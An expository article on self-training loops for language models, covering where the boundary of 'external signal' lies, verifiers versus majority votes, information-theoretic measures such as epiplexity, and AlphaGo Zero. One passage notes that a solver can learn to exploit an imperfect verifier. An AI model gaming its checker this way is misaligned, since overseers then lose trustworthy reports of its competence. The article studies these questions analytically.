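# What counts as external signal in a language model self-training loop

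## The self-training loop and where its boundary can be drawn

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. Self-training is one way to continue training the model after that. The model generates material, some procedure scores or selects it, and a training program updates the model on the result. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Developers use self-training partly because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that people may have little useful feedback to offer a model that already matches them.

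Researchers often report the gains from such loops as self-improvement without outside data. Whether that description is fair depends on which components count as part of the system that improves. A loop may contain a code interpreter, a proof checker, a set of prompts or a hand-written filter, none of which the model made. The *boundary* separates the components of the self-training system from those outside it. An *external signal* is any influence on the training update that comes from outside the boundary, and a loop is *closed* if nothing crosses the boundary after training starts. Researchers draw the boundary in different places, so the same loop can count as closed in one paper and open in another.

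### The parts of a loop

A loop starts from a *base model*, the model as it stands before the first round. Its *pretrained prior* is what it already contains from pretraining. A *proposer* sets tasks, a *solver* attempts them and a *verifier* judges each attempt. Each judgement is called a *verdict*, and is usually "right" or "wrong". An update then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, based on the verdicts. One network often plays several of these roles under different prompts, and some loops have no proposer because people supply the tasks.

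*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in full. The loop follows the design of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 2025 system that generated its own coding problems. The task is to predict what a short Python program will print.

1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output.
3. A filter admits the task to the training pool only if the program runs without error and prints the same thing twice.
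4. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output, 16 times over.
5. The solver earns reward for good predictions, the proposer earns more the more often the solver fails, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the single model that plays both parts.

The model itself does the work in steps 1 and 4. The rest is software that people wrote.

The verdict on an answer can come from a reference solution or from the model's own answers. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the model samples several answers to a question, a program checks each one against a reference solution, and training makes the matching answers more likely; *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives the standard form. A *majority vote* instead treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct. Pu and colleagues ran their loop with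 each type of reward. With the interpreter as reference, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the recorded output and 0 otherwise. With agreement as the reward, a prediction's score is the share of the 16 attempts that gave that answer, so an answer that appears 12 times scores 0.75 whether or not the program prints it.

A solver can learn to exploit an imperfect verifier. The tasks then get worse too, because the proposer adjusts them to how well the solver seems to be doing. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives this as the reason for building self-play around formal verification. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "verifier" for checkers with a soundness guarantee and call a learned or prompted evaluator a "judge".

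### Why imitation alone gives no direction

Suppose a developer removes the verifier and simply trains the model on its own output. Let Q(x) be the probability that the current model produces text x, and R(x) the probability that its successor does. Standard training charges the successor a penalty of −log R(x) for each sample x, which is small when the successor finds the sample likely. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write the average penalty over samples from Q as a sum of two terms:

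$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log R(x)] \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{1}{Q(x)} \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)} \;=\; H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The entropy H(Q) depends only on the old model, so training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖R) measures how far the successor departs from the old model. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

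Suppose a model outputs "12" for an arithmetic question seven times in ten and "15" three times in ten. A successor that gives the two answers in the same proportions has an average loss of 0.88 bits per sample on the model's outputs. A successor that gives "12" nine times in ten has an average loss of 1.10 bits. These losses are the same whether the right answer is 12 or 15, because they depend only on how often each model gives each answer.

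Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, proves the counterpart for reinforcement learning, that a verifier which gives every answer the same score produces an expected update of zero. Each sampled answer pushes the weights in the direction that would make that answer more likely, and the verifier's score multiplies the push. Because probabilities sum to one, whatever one answer gains the others lose, so the pushes cancel on average when all the scores are equal.

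Both results concern averages. A real run draws a finite number of samples, so chance also moves the model, though in no particular direction. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. They show that if each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last one, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time. In the arithmetic example, diversity starts at 0.42. With 100 samples per generation, its expected value after 100 generations is about 0.15, and eventually only one answer survives. The chance that this answer is "12" is still 0.7. Zenil and colleagues stress that this models only resampling, since a neural network does not copy frequencies exactly.

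Putting a checker back into the loop changes the distribution the successor learns to copy, but not the loss. If the right answer is 15 and the checker discards every "12", only samples with "15" remain, and the same log-loss now moves the successor towards 15. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the new target as the model's own probabilities multiplied by an accept-or-reject test and rescaled. Any directed gain in such a loop therefore comes from whatever accepts or rejects the samples.

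A majority vote also accepts and rejects answers, so the argument from imitation does not rule out every closed loop. In the example, the vote discards "15" and moves the successor to "12", which is an improvement if 12 is right. But the vote can be computed from Q alone. It helps only if the model reaches correct answers more consistently than wrong ones, an assumption that *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) states explicitly. If this assumption holds, it is because of what the base model learned beforehand.

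R-Zero, a well-known loop of this type, gives some idea of how far the assumption holds. Its proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree with the vote, so the model supplies the questions, the answer key and the estimate of difficulty. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose until round 4 and had declined by round 15. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated share of correct labels in R-Zero falls from 79% to 63% during training. The two findings are consistent, because the vote is less accurate on harder questions. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further,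 stating that reliable learning requires at least one stage of the loop to have an anchor outside the model. R-Zero's early gains suggest that a loop without such an anchor can still improve for a time, though not reliably.

### The data-processing inequality and what it leaves open

Let X be something we want to know, such as the correct answers to a set of problems, and let Y be data that bear on X. If Z is computed from Y without using anything else that bears on X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) by the data-processing inequality, where I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. Processing Y can therefore lose information about X but cannot add any. To apply the inequality, we must first specify what Y includes. If Y is only the model, a proof checker's verdicts come from outside and the inequality does not cover them. If Y also includes the checker, the inequality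 does cover them, but the upper limit I(X;Y) is higher.

Li and colleagues apply this to each round of a loop. If the next model depends only on the current one and on random numbers, it cannot hold more information about X than the current one does. A further signal S raises this limit by the information S carries about X beyond what the current model already holds. Li and colleagues count S as external if it influences which outputs survive and is not determined by the model's current output distribution alone. Code executors, environments and frozen judges (scoring models that are not updated during training) qualify, but a judge that changes along with the model does not. They mention, without giving figures, that a judge they trained repeatedly on its own earlier judgements accepted fewer responses each round, although the responses stayed the same.

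Their verbal definition and their formula can disagree about whether a judge is external. A frozen copy of the base model is external by the verbal definition, because it stays fixed while the solver changes. But it contains no information about X that the base model lacked, so the extra term in the formula is zero in the first round. In later rounds the copy can restore information the solver has since lost, but it can never raise the loop above its starting point.

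### Two definitions of a closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls a system closed when it has no inputs or outputs. The system contains an *agent* that learns, and an *observer* outside the system measures the agent's performance, either by watching it or by testing a copy. Because the system takes no inputs, these measurements never reach the agent, so it has to learn from a *proxy* inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic, that stands in for what the observer cares about. Schaul calls this process self-improvement when the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and the observer sees its performance keep rising.

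He sets three conditions for this to work:

- *Feedback.* The proxy must be informative enough to learn from, and it must agree with the observer's measure and go on agreeing as the agent changes. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that the feedback marks as bad, but it has no means of correcting the feedback.
- *Coverage.* The agent must keep generating data across the whole range of situations that the observer cares about. Perfect feedback is no help with a behaviour that the agent never tries.
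- *Scale.* The agent needs enough capacity and computation. Schaul treats this as a practical and perhaps temporary limit, and sets it aside in his analysis.

His worked example is a hypothetical system for mathematics. The observer wants to know only whether the system has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The closed system around it also contains Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The proxy reward is one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. The agent also adds lemmas to a list that starts empty. Over time it learns to break theorems into reusable lemmas and proves a growing share of the collection, until the verified proofs include one of the Riemann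 hypothesis and the observer stops the system.

So this closed system contains a checker that programmers wrote and a stock of statements that need not come from the agent. The outside contributions all arrive before the loop starts. Schaul acknowledges that closure places a heavy burden on the system at set-up time, and notes that a domain with verifiable feedback avoids most of the difficulty in his first condition.

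Zenil and colleagues draw the boundary closer to the model. They distinguish autonomy, which means running without people, from what they call endogenisation. In their sense, a loop is closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. They describe three kinds of loop. In a *closed distributional loop*, the model generates examples and its successor learns mainly to match them, which is the imitation case above. In an *externally evaluated loop*, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a rule set, an environment, a benchmark, a verifier or a measurement selects among the results. In a *mechanism-seeking loop*, the system constructs an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or a causal model, derives consequences rather than simply replaying them from its training sample, and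 tests them by observation or formal checking.

Self-play at chess or Go involves external evaluation. A program can produce all of its own games, but its play doesn't change the rules or the win condition, so Zenil and colleagues conclude that the recursion is not closed in the relevant sense. By the same test, Schaul's mathematical system is open because Lean can reject a proof regardless of how confident the agent is.

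The two definitions thus give the same machine opposite labels, without any disagreement about how it behaves. Schaul's definition depends on whether anything enters the system after the start, and that of Zenil and colleagues on whether anything independent of the model can override it. Schaul concludes that a closed system can keep improving as long as its resources last, provided its feedback and coverage remain adequate, while Zenil and colleagues conclude that closed-loop imitation has no direction of improvement. Both conclusions can be right, because Schaul requires his system to contain a critic, which the imitation loop lacks.

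The term is often used more loosely. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes. Yang and colleagues require only that the process run automatically once deployed, and they explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models. By their definition, a loop in which a stronger model grades every answer still counts as self-improvement.

Some systems are hard to place under any of these definitions. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that starts "from zero data", generates its own tasks and needs no reference answers. The proposer and solver start from Qwen3 base models, but the judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model already trained to score responses. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that if every signal originates from one model, it is unclear how new information about preferences could get in. To address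 this, they train the judge further on pairs of responses ranked by how the loop produced them. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same task, and an answer that the two assemble from subtasks ranks above one the solver produces in a single attempt.

Those pairs come from inside the loop, but the judge's initial weights come from an imported reward model. J-Zero kept improving through ten iterations, while two rival methods declined after two. Neither rival learns from an imported reward model, so that comparison alone cannot show what the pairs contributed. A second comparison, in which the same loop did worse with its judge frozen, is better evidence. J-Zero is closed if the boundary includes the reward model, but otherwise the loop began with a substantial import.

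### What a component can supply

Wherever the boundary is drawn, it helps to identify which of four things each component contributes: facts about the world, a criterion of success, computation or a starting point. Many components contribute more than one.

Facts about the world are those that neither the model nor the rules of the task imply, such as a sensor reading, an experimental result or the contents of a document. They don't have to be written by humans to be useful. Zenil and colleagues point out that a large amount of real text may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents, while one failed experiment can change a great deal.

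A criterion of success defines what counts as better. Without the rules of chess, for example, no move would be good or bad, even though the rules tell a player nothing about the world beyond the board. Most loops take a criterion of this kind from outside the model. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun et al., 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% of them close the loop using a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. A single right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so how much information a criterion adds depends heavily on how often the loop applies it and how well the model could have predicted the verdict.

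Computation can help a learner extract more information from the same data, a gain that the data-processing inequality does not capture. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros that contains a single 1, whose position the learner must find. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains 10 bits of information about the position. A learner that can inspect only half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average, because half the time it finds the 1 and half the time it learns only which half to rule out. If it can inspect all the entries, it gets all 10 bits from the same list. Similarly, a program's output is implicit in its code and input, but running the program can give a model an output it could not work out itself. Epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, is one attempt to measure this kind of gain.

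A self-training loop starts from whatever the base model contains. Schaul imagines an agent that begins with a very broad, internet-like distribution of text. He notes that an agent needs some first inputs before it can produce its own, and contrasts language models, which start with broad competence, with AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. A majority-vote loop depends heavily on its starting point. If the base model answers "12" seven times in ten, the vote will very probably return "12", and pretraining has already determined whether that is an improvement.

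## Measures of how much information a component brings in

Suppose a model in a self-training loop has to find a prime factor of 1,022,117, and a short program checks each answer by division. The checker adds no facts about the world, and the number determines the two correct answers, 1,009 and 1,013. But a model that cannot do the division reliably may learn something from the checker's verdict. Shannon's mutual information, Kolmogorov complexity, accessible information and epiplexity give different values for how much information the checker brings in, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the learner can compute.

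### Shannon information and the verdict bound

In Shannon's theory, an event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so less likely events carry more. The entropy of an unknown quantity is the average number of bits its value carries. On average, learning one quantity, V, reduces the entropy of another, X, by their mutual information, I(X;V).

A right-or-wrong verdict V has only two possible values. If a solver's answers are right with probability p, the entropy of a verdict is

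$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

and I(X;V) cannot exceed h(p), whatever X is. Take a solver that succeeds once in eight attempts. "Right" then carries 3 bits but occurs only an eighth of the time, while "wrong" carries about 0.19 bits, so the average is about 0.54 bits. The bound rises to 0.81 bits at a success rate of one in four and to 1 bit at one in two, then falls again as success becomes routine. If the solver always fails or always succeeds, the verdicts carry nothing.

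In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from each verdict without changing the checker. They trained Qwen3 models on software-repair tasks, with eight attempts per task. Their training algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it discards any task on which all eight verdicts agree. About 66% of tasks produce mixed verdicts when the success rate is one in eight, compared with 99% when it is one in two. To move success rates towards one in two, Zhu and colleagues started some attempts from partway through an earlier attempt by the same model. They chose a successful earlier attempt for tasks the model usually failed, and a failed one for tasks it usually solved.

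With this change, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, at step 170 instead of step 300. The number of usable tasks per batch rose from 25.9 to 36.7. Each score averages eight evaluations of one training run, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from chance in training. Still, a 32-billion-parameter model and two smaller models trained on mathematics also learned faster, which suggests that a loop can waste much of the information its checker could provide.

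Verdicts can carry less information than the bound allows. A checker that decided each verdict by a fair coin flip would produce one bit of entropy per verdict but no information about which answers were right.

A deterministic checker can also provide zero information because its verdict follows from what the observer already has. The verdict on a proposed factor follows from the number, the proposed factor and the rule of division. Given all three, the verdict has zero entropy, because in Shannon's theory having the premises is equivalent to having worked out the conclusion. An observer that can compute the verdict itself gains nothing from the checker. However, a model that succeeds one time in eight and cannot predict which attempts will pass can gain up to 0.54 bits from each verdict.

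Because of this gap, two careful people can agree on every detail of a loop and still disagree about whether its checker is external. One may point out that the base model has read many explanations of division, so the verdicts only spell out what follows from what it already has, while the other may point out that the model could not have produced those verdicts on its own. They are calculating entropy conditional on different things, and Shannon's theory does not determine which is right.

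### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. It applies to a single object and needs no probabilities, so we can ask about the complexity of one particular log of verdicts. For any computable function f,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

This is because joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f gives a program that outputs f(x). The constant c covers the few instructions that connect the two parts, and it depends on the programming language but not on x.

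Now let x be the record of every problem and attempt in a training run, and let f be the checker. However many verdicts the checker gives, they can add no more information than the checker's length plus the constant. Suppose a 10-kilobyte (80,000-bit) checker gives a million verdicts to a solver that succeeds one time in eight. Under the verdict bound, these verdicts could carry up to about 544,000 bits. By Kolmogorov complexity they add at most about 80,000, and a program that only tests division would add far less. This measure counts the checker's information once, when the developers install it.

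The same inequality applies to the whole loop. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that software normally samples from a model with a pseudorandom number generator, which makes the entire process deterministic. The final model is then a function of the initial weights, the prompts and the random seed. Its complexity can exceed theirs by at most the length of the training code and the checker, plus the few bits that specify when to stop, so running the loop for a year could add hardly more complexity than running it for an hour.

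That conclusion is correct, but it is of little help in working out what a model can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (kothasuhas, 2025) gives the example of all the theorems that Lean accepts. A short program can run through every possible string of symbols and keep those that pass, so the collection has low Kolmogorov complexity (K), yet most people would regard it as full of structure. The program is short only because the definition of K places no limit on how long it may run. In addition, no algorithm can compute K exactly. Any program that produces the data gives an upper bound, but in general researchers cannot tell how much shorter the best program would be.

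### Accessible information under a computing budget

Zenil and colleagues keep Shannon's measure but restrict what the learner can do with its data. Let M be the unknown thing, D the data, B any fixed background information, and 𝒜_b the set of procedures that a learner can carry out within a budget b. The accessible information is the most that any of those procedures can extract about M:

$$I_b^{\mathrm{acc}}(M;D,B) = \sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}_b} I(M;A(D,B))$$

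A larger budget never reduces this quantity. No budget can raise it above I(M;D,B), the limit that the data-processing inequality imposes.

Take again their list of zeros with a single 1, with n = 1,024 entries and so log₂ n = 10 bits to find out, and suppose the learner can inspect only b = 256 of them. With probability 1/4 it finds the 1, and no uncertainty remains. With probability 3/4 it does not, and the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the other 768 positions, which leaves log₂ 768, or about 9.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is about 7.19 bits, so the learner has gained

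$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b) \;\approx\; 10 - 7.19 \;=\; 2.81 \text{ bits}$$

The list fixes the position completely throughout. The missing 7.19 bits are in the data, but the learner cannot afford to look at them.

Inspecting an entry is equivalent to submitting a guess to a checker and receiving a verdict. The first guess is right with probability 1/1,024, so under the verdict bound its verdict carries at most about 0.011 bits, and 256 such verdicts add up to the same 2.81 bits. If the checker could instead answer questions such as "is it in the first half of the list?", each verdict would carry a full bit and ten would be enough. The information a loop gets from a checker therefore depends on which questions the checker can answer as well as on the number of verdicts. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) measures the value of what related tasks reveal about a problem in verifier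 calls. It also distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use.

In the factoring task, the number 1,022,117 corresponds to the list. It fixes the factors from the start, so if B includes the rule of division, running the checker uses more of the budget but does not raise the ceiling. If B leaves the rule out, the verdicts can raise the ceiling too. Zenil and colleagues do not settle which description applies to such a checker. They treat factoring a large integer as deriving consequences from a fixed input, but they also list independent verification, alongside observation and intervention, as a way to obtain new empirical input. A laboratory test clearly belongs with observation. A division program could be classed as deriving consequences or as supplying new input, depending on what counts as background.

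Anyone who uses accessible information has to choose M in advance and specify which procedures the budget allows. Outside small examples like the list, finding the best procedure can be as hard as solving the original problem. Zenil and colleagues do not offer accessible information as a new universal measure.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that require only a source of data and a time limit. They consider programs that assign a probability to every possible dataset and that can also generate samples, all within a time limit T. With a program P, describing a dataset X takes |P| bits for the program itself and log₂ 1/P(X) bits to pick out X among the possibilities. Let P* be the program with the lowest expected total:

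$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}, \qquad S_T(X)=|P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$$

S_T, the *epiplexity*, measures structure as the length of the best program that runs within the time limit. H_T, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures the part of the data that this program leaves unpredictable. A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than a short one that gives every outcome the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low on both. A dataset has high epiplexity only if it contains regularities that take a long program to describe and that shorten the description of the data by more than the length of that program.

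Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy both have conditional versions, in which the learner is given X and has to predict Y. For example, X could be a number with a proposed factor, and Y the checker's verdict. A learner with enough time to divide can predict every verdict with a short division program, so both quantities are close to zero. A learner without the time might use partial rules, such as the rule that an even number never divides an odd one. Each rule that shortens the encoding of the verdicts by more than its own length adds to the program and so to the epiplexity, while the verdicts the learner still cannot predict count as time-bounded entropy. How much structure and apparent noise the checker supplies therefore depends on the learner's time limit.

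### The pseudorandom-generator theorem

Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator G is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can tell its output from true randomness, except with a tiny advantage ε(k). If U_k stands for k fair coin flips and c for a constant, then

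$$n-2-n\,\varepsilon(k) \;<\; H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \;\le\; n+c, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \;\le\; c+n\,\varepsilon(k)$$

An observer limited to polynomial time finds the output almost as unpredictable as n coin flips and finds almost no structure in it. The seed has a time-bounded entropy of only about k bits, so the generator has added nearly n − k bits. For example, suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million-bit output. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and a program containing the seed and the generator can reproduce the output exactly. But its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits for the limited observer, who doesn't have the seed. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem strictly describes what happens as seeds grow longer.

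The proof uses compression as a test of randomness. A fast model shortens the description of an n-bit string by at least t bits if it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Because probabilities sum to one, at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n possible strings can have a probability that high, so a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether a string is one of them is fast, so the generator's output can pass this check at most ε(k) more often than a random string does. Otherwise, the check would distinguish the generator's output from random strings. Summing the resulting bound, 2^−t + ε(k), over t from 1 to n limits the average saving to 1 + nε(k) bits.

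A second theorem in the same paper is closer to the situation of a solver with a checker. A one-way permutation f maps each input to a different output and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a task gives y = f(x) and the solver must find x, a string of n bits. The checker applies f to the submitted answer and compares the result with y. Since y determines x, the Shannon entropy of x given y is zero, but the time-bounded entropy grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. The correct answer would therefore be informative to a solver with limited computing time, even though the task and the checker already determine it. The checker's verdicts can convey little of that information, because guesses are so rarely right that the verdict bound is close to zero.

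Both theorems assume that secure generators or one-way functions exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. The generator theorem is also about noise rather than structure, since the generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. They show that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, but they do not construct an example, and they describe this amount of structure as very modest. Their evidence that a simple rule can generate a lot of learnable structure is mainly experimental.

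### The cellular-automaton experiment

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 256 rules, and 8 bits are enough to identify one.

Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 64 cells and ran a rule on them for 48 steps. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one without giving them the rule, using 100 million tokens of such pairs for each rule.

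| Rule | New value of a cell | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, or the opposite if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, or the opposite if either neighbour is 1 | Improved slowly and kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

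Rule 15 is easy because each step shifts the whole pattern one cell to the right and flips every cell. The flips cancel over 48 steps, so a model only has to learn the shift. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models could not predict the result at all. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, which a model can learn gradually.

Shannon's measure and Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguish the three cases. In each case, the initial row completely determines the final row, the generating programs differ by at most a few bits, and running them takes the same amount of computation. Only a measure that assumes a limited observer separates a rule whose output a model can learn from from one that produces a trivial pattern or noise. The size of a simulator's code is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

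In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues changed the observer instead of the rule by letting some models write out the intermediate rows before giving the last one. With little computation, these models did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Beyond a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this was probably because the models had learned the short update rule and were applying it step by step. The direct predictors could not do this and had to keep learning more about patterns and collisions. The same automaton therefore supplied a lot of structure to weaker observers but very little to a stronger one.

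Giving the learner the rule can have a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulators of market crises, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A learner too slow to run the code would still have something to learn from the paths.

Finzi and colleagues describe results like these as computation creating information. Zenil and colleagues prefer to say that computation makes existing information accessible. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, similarly says that deterministic processing cannot add Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity but can make hidden structure explicit to a limited observer. Both descriptions fit the rule 54 result. The disagreement is over whether "information" should refer to what is in the data or to what a given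 learner can get out of it.

### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks in their place. Their simpler estimate, prequential coding, comes from the training curve. At step i the model P_i gives some probability to the next training example Z_i before learning from it, and the final model P_M serves as the baseline:

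$$|P_{\mathrm{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 1 bit over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once.

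The prequential estimate is rough because it relies on the difference between two upper limits, which need not itself be an upper limit, and because a program of the estimated length might not run within the time allowed. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student model on samples from a teacher and adds up how far the two differ at each step, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, although the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge further errors from the limited range of architectures and settings they tried, but think these are unlikely to reverse a large difference between datasets. The ranking of the three automaton rules is therefore more reliable than the individual bit counts.

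These methods are also poorly suited to monitoring a loop while it runs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that neither provides a per-batch signal that takes little compute and could guide training directly. The estimates of Finzi and colleagues are also hard to apply to self-training because they start from networks with random weights, whereas a loop starts from a pretrained model that may already have learned much of what its checker or interpreter could add. Their definitions allow for epiplexity conditional on a given model, and they suggest using it to find which data would help a pretrained language model, but they do not measure it. It is therefore still unknown how much structure a Python interpreter adds for a particular base model.

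### Usefulness and truth

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not mean the structure is useful for a particular purpose. In one experiment, they trained models on the same large collection of chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both formats therefore contain the same Shannon information. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, presumably because a model then has to work out how the game could have reached it. After further training on two other tasks, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging who was ahead, but only about as good as the others at solving chess puzzles.

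*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), a follow-up paper, calls epiplexity static because it concerns the structure available in principle and leaves out the resources needed to learn it. This fairly describes the formal definition, which limits how long the best program may run but not how long it takes to find that program. It describes the estimates less well, because they count the computation used for training as well as prediction, though not the computation used to try out different settings.

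*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the name epiplexity for both the description length that Finzi and colleagues define and the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. If a simulator's rules are fixed and known from the start, training on its output can increase the description length but can't add mutual information about the rules. A claim that a self-training loop gained epiplexity is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity increased.

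None of the four measures can show whether a checker is right. Suppose a sound checker's verdicts are all reversed, so that it accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one. The verdict bound is unchanged, because h(p) equals h(1 − p). The mutual information between the verdicts and the truth is also unchanged, because the reversal can be undone. Kolmogorov complexity, accessible information and the total length of the time-bounded description change by at most the few bits needed to describe the reversal. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) builds on the distinction between structure and time-bounded entropy, but it ranks learning problems by the quality of their feedback, from no signal to immediate deterministic verification. A reversed checker can still rank at the top of that scale, because its verdicts are as immediate and deterministic as before. A loop that trained on them would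 receive the same number of bits but learn to give wrong answers.

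## Game rules and win conditions

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They conclude that a program can reach superhuman strength "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". If so, a self-training loop can improve a program a great deal with rules that would fit on a page or two as its external signal.

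### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. The network reads a position and outputs a probability for every possible move, along with a value v that estimates who will win. Training runs as follows:

1. A program sets the network's weights at random, so the first games are random play.
2. Before each move, a *Monte Carlo tree search* runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The rules determine the positions along the way, and the network estimates the value of the last one.
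3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each option. The same network plays both sides.
4. When the game ends, a scoring program applies the rules and records the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. An update moves the network's value estimates towards the results, and its move probabilities towards the search's visit frequencies.

Within a simulation, the search always takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has found beyond that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. The search therefore begins with moves the network favours, gives neglected moves a chance, and returns most often to those that turn out well. The update then reduces the loss

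$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where **p** stands for the network's move probabilities, **π** for the visit frequencies and θ for the weights. The last term keeps the weights small.

The middle term is an imitation loss that trains the network to copy a search, which uses the rules to look ahead and usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. If the network were copying itself, this loss would not push it in any direction. The difference in strength remains large even after training. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with search, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

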